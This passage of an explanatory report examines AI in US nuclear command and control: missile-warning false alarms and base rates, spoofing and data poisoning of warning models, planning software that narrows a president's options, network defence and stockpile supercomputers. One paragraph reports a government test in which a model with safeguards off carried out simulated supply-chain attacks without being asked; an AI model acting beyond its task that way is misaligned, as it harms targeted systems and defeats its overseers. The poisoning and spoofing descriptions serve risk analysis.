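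No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so there are no real examples to train a model on. A model can learn what a missile looks like from data on missile tests, space launches and conventional wars, but it cannot learn from them what distinguishes the start of a nuclear war. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, a decision that requires political and military context a model may lack.

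Engineers can fill some of the gaps with simulated data. For a new rocket, they can calculate how its fuel should burn and how hot the plume should appear to a satellite. Hruby and Miller consider this reasonable for little-tested missiles but warn that simulations cannot fully replace real data. They are especially concerned about hypersonic missiles, which have flown few times and manoeuvre less predictably. A model trained on simulated attacks also learns its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack. It could perform well in other simulations based on those assumptions but fail if an enemy attacked differently.

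Stengel told C4ISRNET that when a country changes its weapons or introduces new ones, Northrop Grumman must add them to the training scenarios. Until then, the model might mistake a new missile for a harmless object. Stengel also said that more sensitive satellites generate more false tracks. A model trained on data from an older satellite may therefore face a different mix of signals when newer ones enter service.

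These limits make a confidence score hard to interpret. A score of 95 per cent might mean that the system classified 95 out of 100 similar test cases correctly, but that is useful only if the new event resembles the test cases. Engineers normally check such scores against the outcomes of many real cases, but they cannot do this for nuclear attacks.

### What one alarm is worth

Even an accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is very rare. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe the real US system. Suppose that each time the system checks for an attack, the chance that one is under way is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks when there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

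chance of attack after an alarm = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The result is about 1 per cent.

Ten million checks would include 100 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real. The table shows what happens if a second sensor with the same accuracy must also agree.

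| Evidence of attack | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 10 | About 91% |
| Two sensors; the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | About 2% |

Two independent sensors make the warning far more reliable because they rarely give false alarms at the same time. If the second sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, almost all of that benefit would disappear. Even if it repeated just 1 per cent of them, the chance that a joint alarm was real would fall to about 50 per cent.

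The main danger of letting one AI model interpret both infrared and radar data is that a flaw in the model could make it misread both in the same way, even though the sensors use different physics. Two separate models could also share errors if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. A combined score might hide a useful disagreement between the sensors. An operator who sees only "95 per cent" would not know that the satellite had reported a missile and the radar had detected nothing.

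Better accuracy does not fully make up for a loss of independence between sensors. If software removed 80 per cent of the false alarms in the example but half of the rest still affected both sensors, the chance that a joint alarm was real would rise only from 2 to about 9 per cent. With two less accurate but independent sensors, the chance would be 91 per cent.

The issue may become more pressing with hypersonic missiles, which ground radars detect late in flight. Hruby and Miller suggest that a future system might therefore rely on two different types of space sensor instead of a satellite and a radar. Such a system could still satisfy the two-sensor rule, but its reliability would depend partly on whether the satellites shared processing software, communication links or training data.

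The example also shows how wrong a model's confidence score could be. With the assumed accuracy, an alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If engineers trained a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and normal periods, its score after one alarm could be 99.9 per cent. At the assumed real-world frequency of attacks, the correct figure would be about 1 per cent. Engineers can correct for this difference only with an estimate of how likely an attack is, which sensor data alone cannot provide. That estimate should rise in a severe crisis. If it were 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, the same alarm from one sensor would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack.

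### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because simulated data from a test had entered the live warning computer. Fighter aircraft took off during the alert. Officers ended it after contacting the satellite and radar sites directly and learning that none had detected any missiles.

On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, showed two incoming missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers concluded that the alarm was false because the numbers changed without any sensible pattern, different command posts saw different figures, and the warning sensors had reported nothing. NORAD's equipment regularly sent test messages with zeros in the field for the number of missiles, and a faulty computer chip had changed some of those zeros to twos. The same fault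 caused another false alarm three days later.

In the best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of five US missiles after its sensors detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), the system gave the warning its "highest" level of confidence, sounded a siren and flashed "launch" on a large red screen. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning and reported a malfunction. He thought a real US first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

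Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. His judgement was correct, but the outcome could easily have been different with another officer. He also relied on an idea of how the United States would start a war, which did not come from the satellite data.

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked properly, and the errors arose in the computers and communications between the sensors and the screens. A better classifier of missile tracks would probably not have helped in 1979, because the test data were supposed to look like an attack. Software that checked for odd patterns might have caught the jumping numbers of 1980. The 1983 alarm, in which a sensor registered reflected sunlight as missiles, most resembles the errors that the Space Force's false-track software is meant to prevent.

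In both US cases, officers stopped the alarm by looking for evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Officers using a future warning system with AI would also need a way to check warnings without relying on the AI, such as direct access to the radar crews and the original sensor readings. Someone who can consult only the model's summary is less able to make this check, even with formal authority to reject the warning.

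### Corrupted data and fabricated messages

An opponent might try to cause errors through a spoofing attack, which gives a sensor or model misleading input. Researchers have shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition model misclassify a picture. Horowitz and colleagues warned that such attacks can make neural networks give wrong answers with high confidence, and wrote in 2019 that there was no known solution. Hruby and Miller write that an attacker could use spoofing to hide a real launch from missile warning systems, or a third country could fake signs of a launch to provoke or distract a nuclear state.

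Fooling a missile-warning satellite this way would be much harder than altering a digital photograph. An attacker would need to create a convincing heat source that the satellite could see, or break into the secure systems that carry and process its data. Fooling a radar at the same time would require a second method. But if one model processed the data from both, an attacker who compromised that model or its inputs might defeat both checks at once.

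In data poisoning, an attacker inserts misleading examples into the training data, perhaps teaching the model to ignore a certain type of missile. Hruby and Miller note that such tampering is often hard to detect until the model makes a mistake. Regular retraining for new weapons gives attackers repeated chances to insert bad data. An opponent can also influence the data without hacking, by leaving the manoeuvres it would use in a war out of its missile tests.

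Deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or videos, could mislead leaders without interfering with the warning system. Shanahan gives the example of a fake statement by a senior political or military leader during a crisis. He also warns that language models could produce disinformation tailored to manipulate warning indicators, public opinion or internal military communications. He presents these as risks and cites no case in which they affected a nuclear decision.

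A convincing deepfake would matter most alongside an ambiguous alarm. In the base-rate example, a single alarm meant a 1 per cent chance of attack in normal times, but about 50 per cent when an attack already seemed more likely. A fake declaration of war could make an attack seem more likely to a leader even while every sensor worked normally. The two-sensor rule does not cover such information, so staff would need a separate way to verify it, for example by calling the other government.

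False information could also spread from one AI system to another. Shanahan warns that a small error in an intelligence model may grow as other models use its output. If one system wrongly reported that missile crews were preparing to launch, the warning software might treat a faint infrared signal as more credible. An analyst might then see two reports that seem to confirm each other, although the first influenced the second. Shanahan adds that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they see.

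### Would AI reduce false alarms?

Agahi argues that analysts may struggle to process satellite, radar and intelligence data quickly enough in a crisis. AI software that removes obvious errors would let them concentrate on credible threats. Comparing a signal with past launches could show that it is false, and monitoring the sensors could reveal a technical failure. Hruby and Miller conclude that AI would probably improve stability if the United States used it with its current sensors and managed the risks. Faster analysis could also give leaders slightly more time to decide.

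The 80 per cent reduction in the Space Force study supports part of this argument. It shows that machine learning can remove many false tracks, but not that it would prevent many false warnings of nuclear attack. The existing system already rejects thousands of false tracks a month before they reach national leaders. The rare alarms that get further may have different causes, as they did in 1979 and 1980. The false tracks that remain after filtering would also tend to be those that look most like real missiles, and analysts used to a reliable filter may trust them too readily.

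A stricter filter reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a real missile. Engineers can measure this trade-off for ordinary launches, for which they have data, but they can measure it less confidently for a surprise attack using new weapons. Political and military leaders therefore share in deciding how many false alarms to accept.

Agahi also doubts that more information necessarily produces better decisions. She points to the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets. A strike on 28 February hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. For Agahi, the strike illustrates the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. Choosing a target is a different task from detecting a missile, so the strike is weak evidence of how often a warning model would fail. It is more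 relevant to the final assessment, when officers must judge whether a confident conclusion rests on sound information.

Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that warning models should be understandable and continuously tested, but that neither sufficiently transparent models nor suitable test procedures existed. These requirements are easier to meet for a tool that labels false tracks from one type of satellite, because engineers can compare its labels with real launches, and operators can inspect the tracks it rejects and check its results against separate radar data. A model that combines every source into a single judgement of whether an attack is under way would be much harder to test, and an error in it could leave operators without the independent evidence they need to recognise a false alarm.

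## AI in planning, advice and network defence at Strategic Command

Once officers have assessed a warning, STRATCOM must be able to tell the president what US forces could do in response. Its staff need to know which weapons are ready, match them to targets, present the options, and run the networks that carry this information. STRATCOM's commanders want AI to help with all these tasks. Public evidence of its use is strongest for routine work such as maintenance and weakest for advice to a president.

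### From maintenance to presidential advice

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that STRATCOM was "developing" AI-assisted decision support tools to help leaders respond to complex situations when time is short. He also admitted that the command still struggled to use the data these tools would need. Records came in incompatible formats, staff entered some of them by hand, and new systems waited a long time for "authority to operate", the security approval a military network requires. Cotton said "we still have a long way to go", although university research centres were already helping to make the data more accessible.

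A month later, Cotton gave an example of how he expected AI to help. If a president asked how to carry out a particular plan, Cotton wanted to reply with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). AI could save time by processing surveillance data and tracking the status of US forces. Cotton distinguished this planning work from decision-making and said STRATCOM would never have a machine like the WOPR, the fictional computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

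Other officers have described earlier-stage ideas. At a conference in March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and ICBMs, imagined AI choosing the fastest and most secure path for sending an order from the president to a crew. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using past records to predict equipment faults and spot trends in cyber threats. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* raises the possibility of using AI to collect recurring observations from nuclear wargames so that the organisation learns from them.

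Predictive maintenance is the most advanced of these uses. AIwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs* (2022) reported that Global Strike Command planned to deploy software from Virtualitics to make its bombers and ICBMs more reliable. Such software searches maintenance records for patterns that tend to precede a failure, so that mechanics can replace a part early. As with monitoring warning sensors, there are many ordinary faults to learn from, and mechanics soon find out whether a prediction was right. An error usually leads to an unnecessary inspection or a late repair.

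AI is also entering NC3 cybersecurity, according to Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote a 2024 article on AI and nuclear stability and discussed it again with War on the Rocks (2026). They did not name a particular system.

| Use of AI | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting faults in bombers and ICBMs | Closest to fielded; planned deployment announced in 2022 | AIwire |
| Sorting intelligence and force data | In development, with data problems in 2024 | Cotton |
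| Decision support for senior leaders | In development in 2024 | Cotton |
| Protecting NC3 networks | Under way in 2026; no system named | War on the Rocks |
| Choosing routes for orders | Proposed in 2025 | TWZ |
| Learning from wargames | Proposed | Air University |

### What the budget confirms

The Air Force pays for STRATCOM's main planning software through the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System programme. The Air Force requested $75.2 million for research and development in fiscal year 2026, according to HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a summary of the budget line. A separate request for $6.4 million covers equipment, including servers and workstations that the programme replaces every four years.

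The programme merges several older nuclear planning systems. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System* describes one component that tracks force readiness, another that analyses how well the forces would survive, and a third that supports planning and the execution of orders at fixed and mobile command posts. The Mission Planning and Analysis System models air and missile warfare, from limited engagements to large operations. The University of Nebraska's National Strategic Research Institute has worked on it since 2017. The institute's *NSRI delivering to USSTRATCOM mission planning analysis system* (2023) announced a $4 million contract that brought its total awards to $13 million.

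These budget lines confirm that STRATCOM is modernising the software it uses to prepare options, as Cotton said, but not that the software uses AI. The equipment budget description mentions decision support and crisis planning, which ordinary programs can handle, but not AI or machine learning. This omission does not contradict Cotton, because a short public summary could leave out a secret or minor AI feature.

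Two other documents suggest that the nuclear forces had not settled the matter. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM needed data scientists with AI expertise, and he spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (quoted in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). An ICBM wing and Global Strike Command's intelligence staff have proposed an Air University research topic, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*. It covers the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control, and where else the forces could safely use AI if it is kept out.

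### How software can narrow a president's choices

Cotton's distinction between planning and deciding is less clear when software selects which plans a president sees. In a hypothetical example that does not describe a STRATCOM system, an enemy has used one nuclear weapon against a US base overseas, and the president asks for options within ten minutes.

The tool first collects data on enemy targets, the weather and the readiness of US forces. Some of this data will be old or missing. For example, a submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, so the tool needs a rule about whether to count its missiles as available. A cautious rule could remove a usable option before anyone has considered it.

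The tool then discards options that fail a preset test, such as reaching the target within an hour. It gives each remaining option marks between 0 and 1 for military effect, speed and restraint, where a high mark for restraint means a low risk of escalation. It multiplies each mark by a weight and adds the results:

score = (weight of effect × effect) + (weight of speed × speed) + (weight of restraint × restraint)

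The table compares two sets of weights. One gives 50 per cent to effect, 30 to speed and 20 to restraint. The other gives 30 per cent to effect, 10 to speed and 60 to restraint.

| Option | Effect | Speed | Restraint | Score, priority on effect | Score, priority on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike by ICBM | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Nuclear strike by bomber | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
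| Conventional strike | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wait and gather information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Finally, the tool writes a one-page summary of the two highest-scoring options for the president. Both are nuclear strikes if the priority is effect, but if the priority is restraint, they are a conventional strike and a recommendation to wait. The intelligence and forces are the same in both cases, and the program works correctly. An engineer or planner determined which options the president sees by setting the weights months earlier.

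Small errors in the data can also change which options appear on the page. If an up-to-date report raised the conventional strike's mark for effect from 0.5 to 0.6, the strike's score when effect has priority would rise to 0.64, and it would replace the bomber strike. A language model writing the summary could introduce another error by changing "might destroy the launchers" to "would destroy the launchers".

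Human advisers also narrow a president's choices. Planners wrote the existing strike options long before any crisis, and a briefing officer decides which to mention first. Software could improve on this because staff can inspect its weights in peacetime, test them against many scenarios and correct them, which is harder with a general's intuition. The software might also find a limited or conventional option that no existing plan contains.

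A president can ask a general why an option is missing, but if a program discarded it, the people in the conference may not know it existed. A safer summary would always include waiting as an option, show how the ranking changes under different weights, and list the discarded options with the reason for each. Reading all this would take time, which reduces the speed advantage Cotton wants.

Official pledges of human control do not remove this problem. Neuman told the March 2025 conference that a person must stay involved because nobody could tell whether AI's output was right if its data had been corrupted. But the person reviewing that output would need a separate source of information to judge it, as with missile warnings.

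### The Soviet VRYAN program

The Soviet Union built a computer model that expressed its strategic position relative to the United States as a single number. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran the model as part of VRYAN, a program named after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a once-secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a database of about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political conditions. The computer combined them into a measure of Soviet power, on a scale that set US power at 100.

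Soviet specialists thought the country would be safe from a US first strike at a score of 60 or more, and they preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The drop meant that the model had measured a larger US lead, not that it had detected preparations for an attack. Its designers had assumed that the United States would become more likely to strike as its lead grew. A leader who read the score as the risk of attack was relying on that assumption, however good the 40,000 items were.

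The KGB also told officers abroad to watch for signs of war, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe in them. Moscow could then take the reports as evidence for its fears, so more data made the warning less reliable.

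Historians disagree about how much all this frightened Soviet leaders. The advisory board thought their fear in 1983 was probably real, but a US intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that they did not expect an imminent war. No public evidence shows that VRYAN's number led anyone to order an attack. VRYAN is therefore a good example of how a model can make a theory look like a measurement, but it is weak evidence of how often such a model would cause a war.

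In the 1980s, American analysts used the RAND Strategy Assessment System, an automated wargame, to study nuclear forces and escalation. Rule-based programs called "Sams" and "Ivans" made decisions for the United States and the Soviet Union. A wrong assumption does less harm in such a study, because analysts can change a rule and run the game again before anyone acts on the result.

### How conventional AI can reach nuclear decisions

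Even if STRATCOM kept AI out of its nuclear planning software, AI could influence nuclear decisions through data from other networks. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control project aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons from all the services. The project's strategy has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). AI is central to "make sense", in which software organises and analyses incoming information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with this network.

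An AI error could travel through such a network even if no AI were installed in NC3. Suppose a model built for conventional war wrongly labels a lorry in a satellite image as a mobile missile launcher. The label appears on a shared map of enemy forces, where a nuclear planner sees a launcher leaving its base but not the original image or the model's level of confidence. The model's designers may have accepted such errors because pilots would check a target before bombing it. In a nuclear crisis, officers might conclude from the same label that an opponent was preparing to fire.

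Cotton acknowledged this danger in his 2024 speech and called for research into the "cascading effects" of AI models and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Part of the difficulty is record-keeping. If each item on the map carried a note of which model had produced it and from what data, a nuclear planner could treat it with suitable caution, but those notes would have to stay attached through every transfer between systems.

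Nuclear and conventional planning are also becoming more closely linked. In written answers to senators in 2025 (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*), Correll promised to keep revising STRATCOM's plans to integrate nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities. He wanted conventional hypersonic weapons that could hit distant, urgent targets without nuclear escalation. According to U.S. Air Force budget documents, STRATCOM's planning software has covered both nuclear and conventional attacks for years. The new planning system includes a web application that lets other commands work on plans together over the military's classified networks.

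Integration has a benefit, since a president with a credible conventional option has less reason to choose a nuclear one. But the conventional option's data and software also become part of the nuclear discussion. In the ranking example above, an AI estimate of how well a conventional strike would work could determine whether the president saw two nuclear options or one.

Missile warning could acquire similar connections. Correll supported adding "non-traditional sensors" to the system that warns of an attack and assesses it, because more sources could make warnings more accurate. If those sensors came with AI software designed for another purpose, that software's errors would also enter the warning system.

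The wider network is far from complete. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide investment in the project and measure its progress. It is unclear how much AI-processed data already reaches STRATCOM through the network. Hays argues that NC3 must fit in with the project, but that nuclear safeguards should not give way to the project's other goals.

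### The 2026 strategy and commercial language models

The Pentagon is now pressing every command to use AI faster. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sent an AI strategy to the heads of all combatant commands, including STRATCOM (Department of War, 2026, a secondary name the Department of Defense adopted in September 2025). The strategy directs the department's organisations to make their data centrally available for training and analysis. It was the department's third AI strategy in four years (Defense One, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy*, 2026).

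The strategy creates seven "pace-setting projects", some of which resemble STRATCOM's work. According to ExecutiveGov, Agent Network will use AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) for battle management and decision support. Ender's Foundry concerns simulation. Project Grant is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures to dynamic pressure", which could describe a wide range of work, from planning bomber flights to advising on threats.

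MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy* reports that each command had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that would follow these examples. The department planned monthly reviews and expected initial demonstrations within six months. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a new Barrier Removal Board can waive internal requirements that slow the delivery of AI, unless a law imposes them. Such waivers could shorten the approval delays that Cotton complained about, but they could also remove a test that would have found a fault. A fault could do much more harm in a nuclear planning tool than in an office assistant.

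Another of the projects, GenAI.mil, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. MeriTalk says GenAI.mil will operate at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for sensitive but unclassified data, and at higher levels, which would include secret networks.

None of these accounts of the strategy mentions the use of a commercial language model in nuclear planning or command. However, a system for all the department's staff would presumably be available to people at STRATCOM. An officer could use it to summarise an unclassified report on Russian politics, and the summary could later inform a briefing on Russian intentions. That would be another example of indirect integration, and outsiders would find it hard to detect because nobody would have bought a "nuclear AI" system.

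### Defending the networks

Cyber defence matters more as NC3 moves from analogue to digital equipment. Hays writes that digital systems offer more speed and resilience but add weaknesses in software, networks and supply chains. In his opening statement to senators in March 2026, Correll put cyber first among five changing threats, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026).

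Several organisations share the defence of NC3. The military services build and run most of the equipment, and STRATCOM sets common requirements and engineering standards. The director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, who also leads the Pentagon's cyber defence organisation, monitors the networks. Correll told senators in 2025 that he had high confidence in the system and that it had made "tremendous strides" in cybersecurity over two years, partly because Congress had set aside money for it. He is a senior officer of the command responsible, and his unclassified judgement is not an independent test.

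Machine learning can help detect intruders by learning what normal network traffic looks like. If a maintenance computer that usually sends a short daily report suddenly contacts a server holding war plans, the software can alert an analyst. The method may work better on NC3 than on an office network, because much NC3 traffic should follow fixed procedures. But a crisis would change the traffic as commanders sent more messages and crews switched to backup systems. The software might then raise more false alarms when analysts had the least time to investigate them.

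Designers must also decide whether the software may act on its own. Disconnecting a suspicious computer within seconds could stop an attack that might spread while the software waited for a person's approval, but it could also cut a link that the president needed. An attacker might even fake an intrusion to make the software disconnect a healthy part of the network.

Neuman's idea of letting AI choose routes involves a similar trade-off. Software might detect that an opponent was jamming a satellite and send an order by undersea cable instead. But NC3 currently protects orders by sending them over several routes at once. If a program sent an order only by the route it ranked highest, one mistake could stop the order from arriving. AI would be safer if it added routes or changed their priority without closing any.

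US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, is also seeking money for AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the funding would pay for AI to speed up the analysis of malicious software, automate more intelligence work, and help find targets and plan attacks faster. Other countries can use AI for the same purposes, so better defensive software does not necessarily make NC3 safer.

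Commercial models show how quickly attackers' tools are improving. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. Without being asked to, the model completed an attack through the target's software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

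The institute ran a simulation, so these results do not show that Astra could break into NC3. OpenAI also limits access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and many nuclear systems use special equipment and isolated networks. An attack through a supplier is more plausible, since even an isolated system needs new parts and software updates.

Defenders can use similar models to find weaknesses in their own code, but NC3's many systems have several owners, and engineers must test each repair before installing it on a network that must never stop working. An attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, so AI probably helps attackers first unless defenders can also repair and test systems faster. An attacker could do serious damage without sending a false launch order, since altering the readiness data in a planning tool could remove an option from the president's list. Correll has argued,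 according to GovCIO Media, that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions.

### Is nuclear AI taking a back seat?

Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They said that, apart from work such as NC3 cybersecurity, the department was concentrating on military planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

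This seems to conflict with Saltini and colleagues' view that AI integration into the nuclear system is highly likely to be under way. Officers' statements also suggest rapid change. According to TWZ, Neuman warned at the March 2025 conference that the United States would lose if it ignored AI, but he was describing what the next generation of NC3 should contain. Neither Correll's opening statement to the Senate a year later, which referred to rapid technological change, nor the budget summary for STRATCOM's planning equipment mentions AI.

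The available evidence supports Scharre and Depp on the Pentagon's priorities. The most advanced publicly described nuclear uses of AI are maintenance and cybersecurity, while US forces have already used AI for conventional operations in the war against Iran. However, Scharre and Depp's judgement comes from an interview and does not include a count of projects, and secret programmes could change this assessment.

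AI could affect nuclear decisions even while nuclear projects have a low priority, because intelligence analysis and conventional planning are two of the main sources of information for nuclear planning. Rapid adoption in those areas could affect STRATCOM sooner than a slow project inside NC3, and with less nuclear-specific testing. The planning system's contracts may provide clearer evidence of AI's role. While Cotton was still in command, Defense Daily reported that the Air Force would reopen some of the software contracts to competition over the following three years. If the new requirements include machine learning that ranks or summarises options, AI will have moved from the edges of nuclear planning into the advice that a president receives.

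## Supercomputers and the nuclear stockpile

The largest publicly known computers in the US nuclear enterprise belong to the laboratories that design and maintain warheads, not to STRATCOM. Those laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. They use the computers mainly to judge whether weapons designed decades ago would still work, because the United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992. AI now helps with some of this work, but the laboratories rely mostly on physics simulation, which is much older than modern machine learning.

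### Judging a warhead without exploding it

Until 1992, designers who disagreed about a warhead could explode one underground in Nevada and measure the result. The government stopped these tests that year and, according to NNSA, launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1995 to keep the stockpile safe, secure and effective. The program relies on computer simulation, the records of more than 1,000 past tests, and experiments that reproduce small parts of a nuclear explosion.

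Warheads change as they age. Plutonium decays slowly, which damages the metal from inside and leaves helium in it. Plastics and chemical explosives break down. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion, decays by half about every 12 years, so technicians must replace it regularly. They also take some warheads apart each year to look for cracks, corrosion and other defects. The laboratories must then work out whether a defect would make the weapon fail.

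They do this with physics codes, programs that solve equations for how materials move, heat up and react. A code divides the warhead into many small cells and stores the density, temperature and pressure in each. It calculates how neighbouring cells affect each other over a tiny fraction of a second, updates the values, and repeats until the simulated explosion is over. Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) describes these simulations as "multiphysics" because one calculation has to combine chemical explosives, moving metal, nuclear reactions and radiation.

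Halving the width of each cell in a simulation in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows about sixteenfold. A crack or a small gap between parts may be too narrow for a coarse simulation to represent, which is one reason the laboratories keep buying faster machines.

Even a detailed simulation can be wrong because every code contains approximations, so researchers check codes against measurements from past nuclear tests. A code with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce old results for the wrong reasons, so a match is stronger evidence if nobody used that test to adjust the code. Researchers also check codes against new experiments. Livermore's National Ignition Facility uses lasers to heat and compress tiny samples, and scientists in Nevada compress plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a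 self-sustaining chain reaction. Each experiment tests only part of a warhead's physics.

The laboratories then compare the safety margin with the uncertainty, a method they call quantification of margins and uncertainties:

confidence ratio = (best estimate − minimum needed) / uncertainty

In an invented example, one stage of a warhead must release at least 60 units of energy to set off the next. If the code's best estimate is 100 units and the uncertainty is 20, the margin is 40 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Ageing might lower the estimate to 85 and, because old material is less well understood, raise the uncertainty to 30. The margin would then be 25, smaller than the uncertainty, and the ratio would fall to about 0.8. The warhead would probably still work, but the laboratories could respond by replacing a part or doing experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

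The uncertainty estimate is the hardest number to defend. Researchers can vary the known inputs, such as the density of a metal, and see how much the result changes, but this does not account for physical effects that nobody has thought to include.

These results feed into an annual assessment. The directors of the three laboratories each report on the weapons they are responsible for and say whether an explosive test is needed to resolve a problem. The STRATCOM commander gives a separate judgement. The reports go to the secretaries of energy and defense, who send them to the president. People therefore make the final judgement and have months to question a simulation before accepting it.

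The evidence is strongest for warheads that closely resemble the ones the United States tested, and it weakens as materials age or designs change. This limit matters now because the laboratories are also using their newest supercomputer to develop two modernised warheads, the W87-1 and the W93, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024).

### The machines and their speeds

That computer is El Capitan, at Livermore. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) put its cost at $600 million. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists its measured speed as 1,809 petaflops, or about 1.8 quintillion calculations per second. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about seven years to do what El Capitan does in one second.

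The table gives the June 2026 speeds for El Capitan and Crossroads. The other speeds come from an older version of Wikipedia's *List of the top supercomputers in the United States*.

| Machine | Laboratory | Measured speed (petaflops) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 1,809 | Classified stockpile simulation |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | 208 | Unclassified research on a similar design |
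| Venado | Los Alamos | 99 | AI and simulation; on a classified network since 2025 |
| El Dorado | Sandia | 68 | Same architecture as El Capitan |
| Crossroads | Los Alamos and Sandia | 30 | Stockpile simulation; due for replacement in 2027 |

These speeds come from a test called Linpack, in which a computer solves a very large set of equations. Linpack suits modern processors and overstates how fast they run many physics codes. TOP500 also publishes results from a second test, HPCG, in which processors spend more time fetching data from memory, as they do in many of those codes. El Capitan reaches only 17.4 petaflops on HPCG, less than 1 per cent of its Linpack speed. It is 60 times as fast as Crossroads on Linpack but only 18 times as fast on HPCG, so a laboratory moving a code from Crossroads to El Capitan should not expect it to run 60 times as fast.

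El Capitan was the fastest computer on the TOP500 list until June 2026, when China's LineShine overtook it with 2,198 petaflops. The list's top ten had not changed by November. There is no public evidence that China uses LineShine for nuclear weapons. A stockpile programme also needs more than computing speed, including test results to check its codes against. China has far fewer of these than the United States because it carried out about 45 nuclear tests.

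StorageNewsletter's *SC25* reproduces Los Alamos's announcement that a computer called Mission will replace Crossroads in 2027 and do only classified work. It should be able to run several large simulations at once. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a companion machine, Vision, will succeed Venado in supporting basic science and AI, with full deployment planned for 2028. NVIDIA, which makes the processors, has announced a third Los Alamos machine called Veritas.

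NNSA (2026) says the technology "can reduce discovery time from months to minutes", but this is a claim about future machines, not a measurement. In July 2026 the first server with the new processors was due to arrive at Los Alamos for a test bed, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026).

### When AI chips suit physics less well

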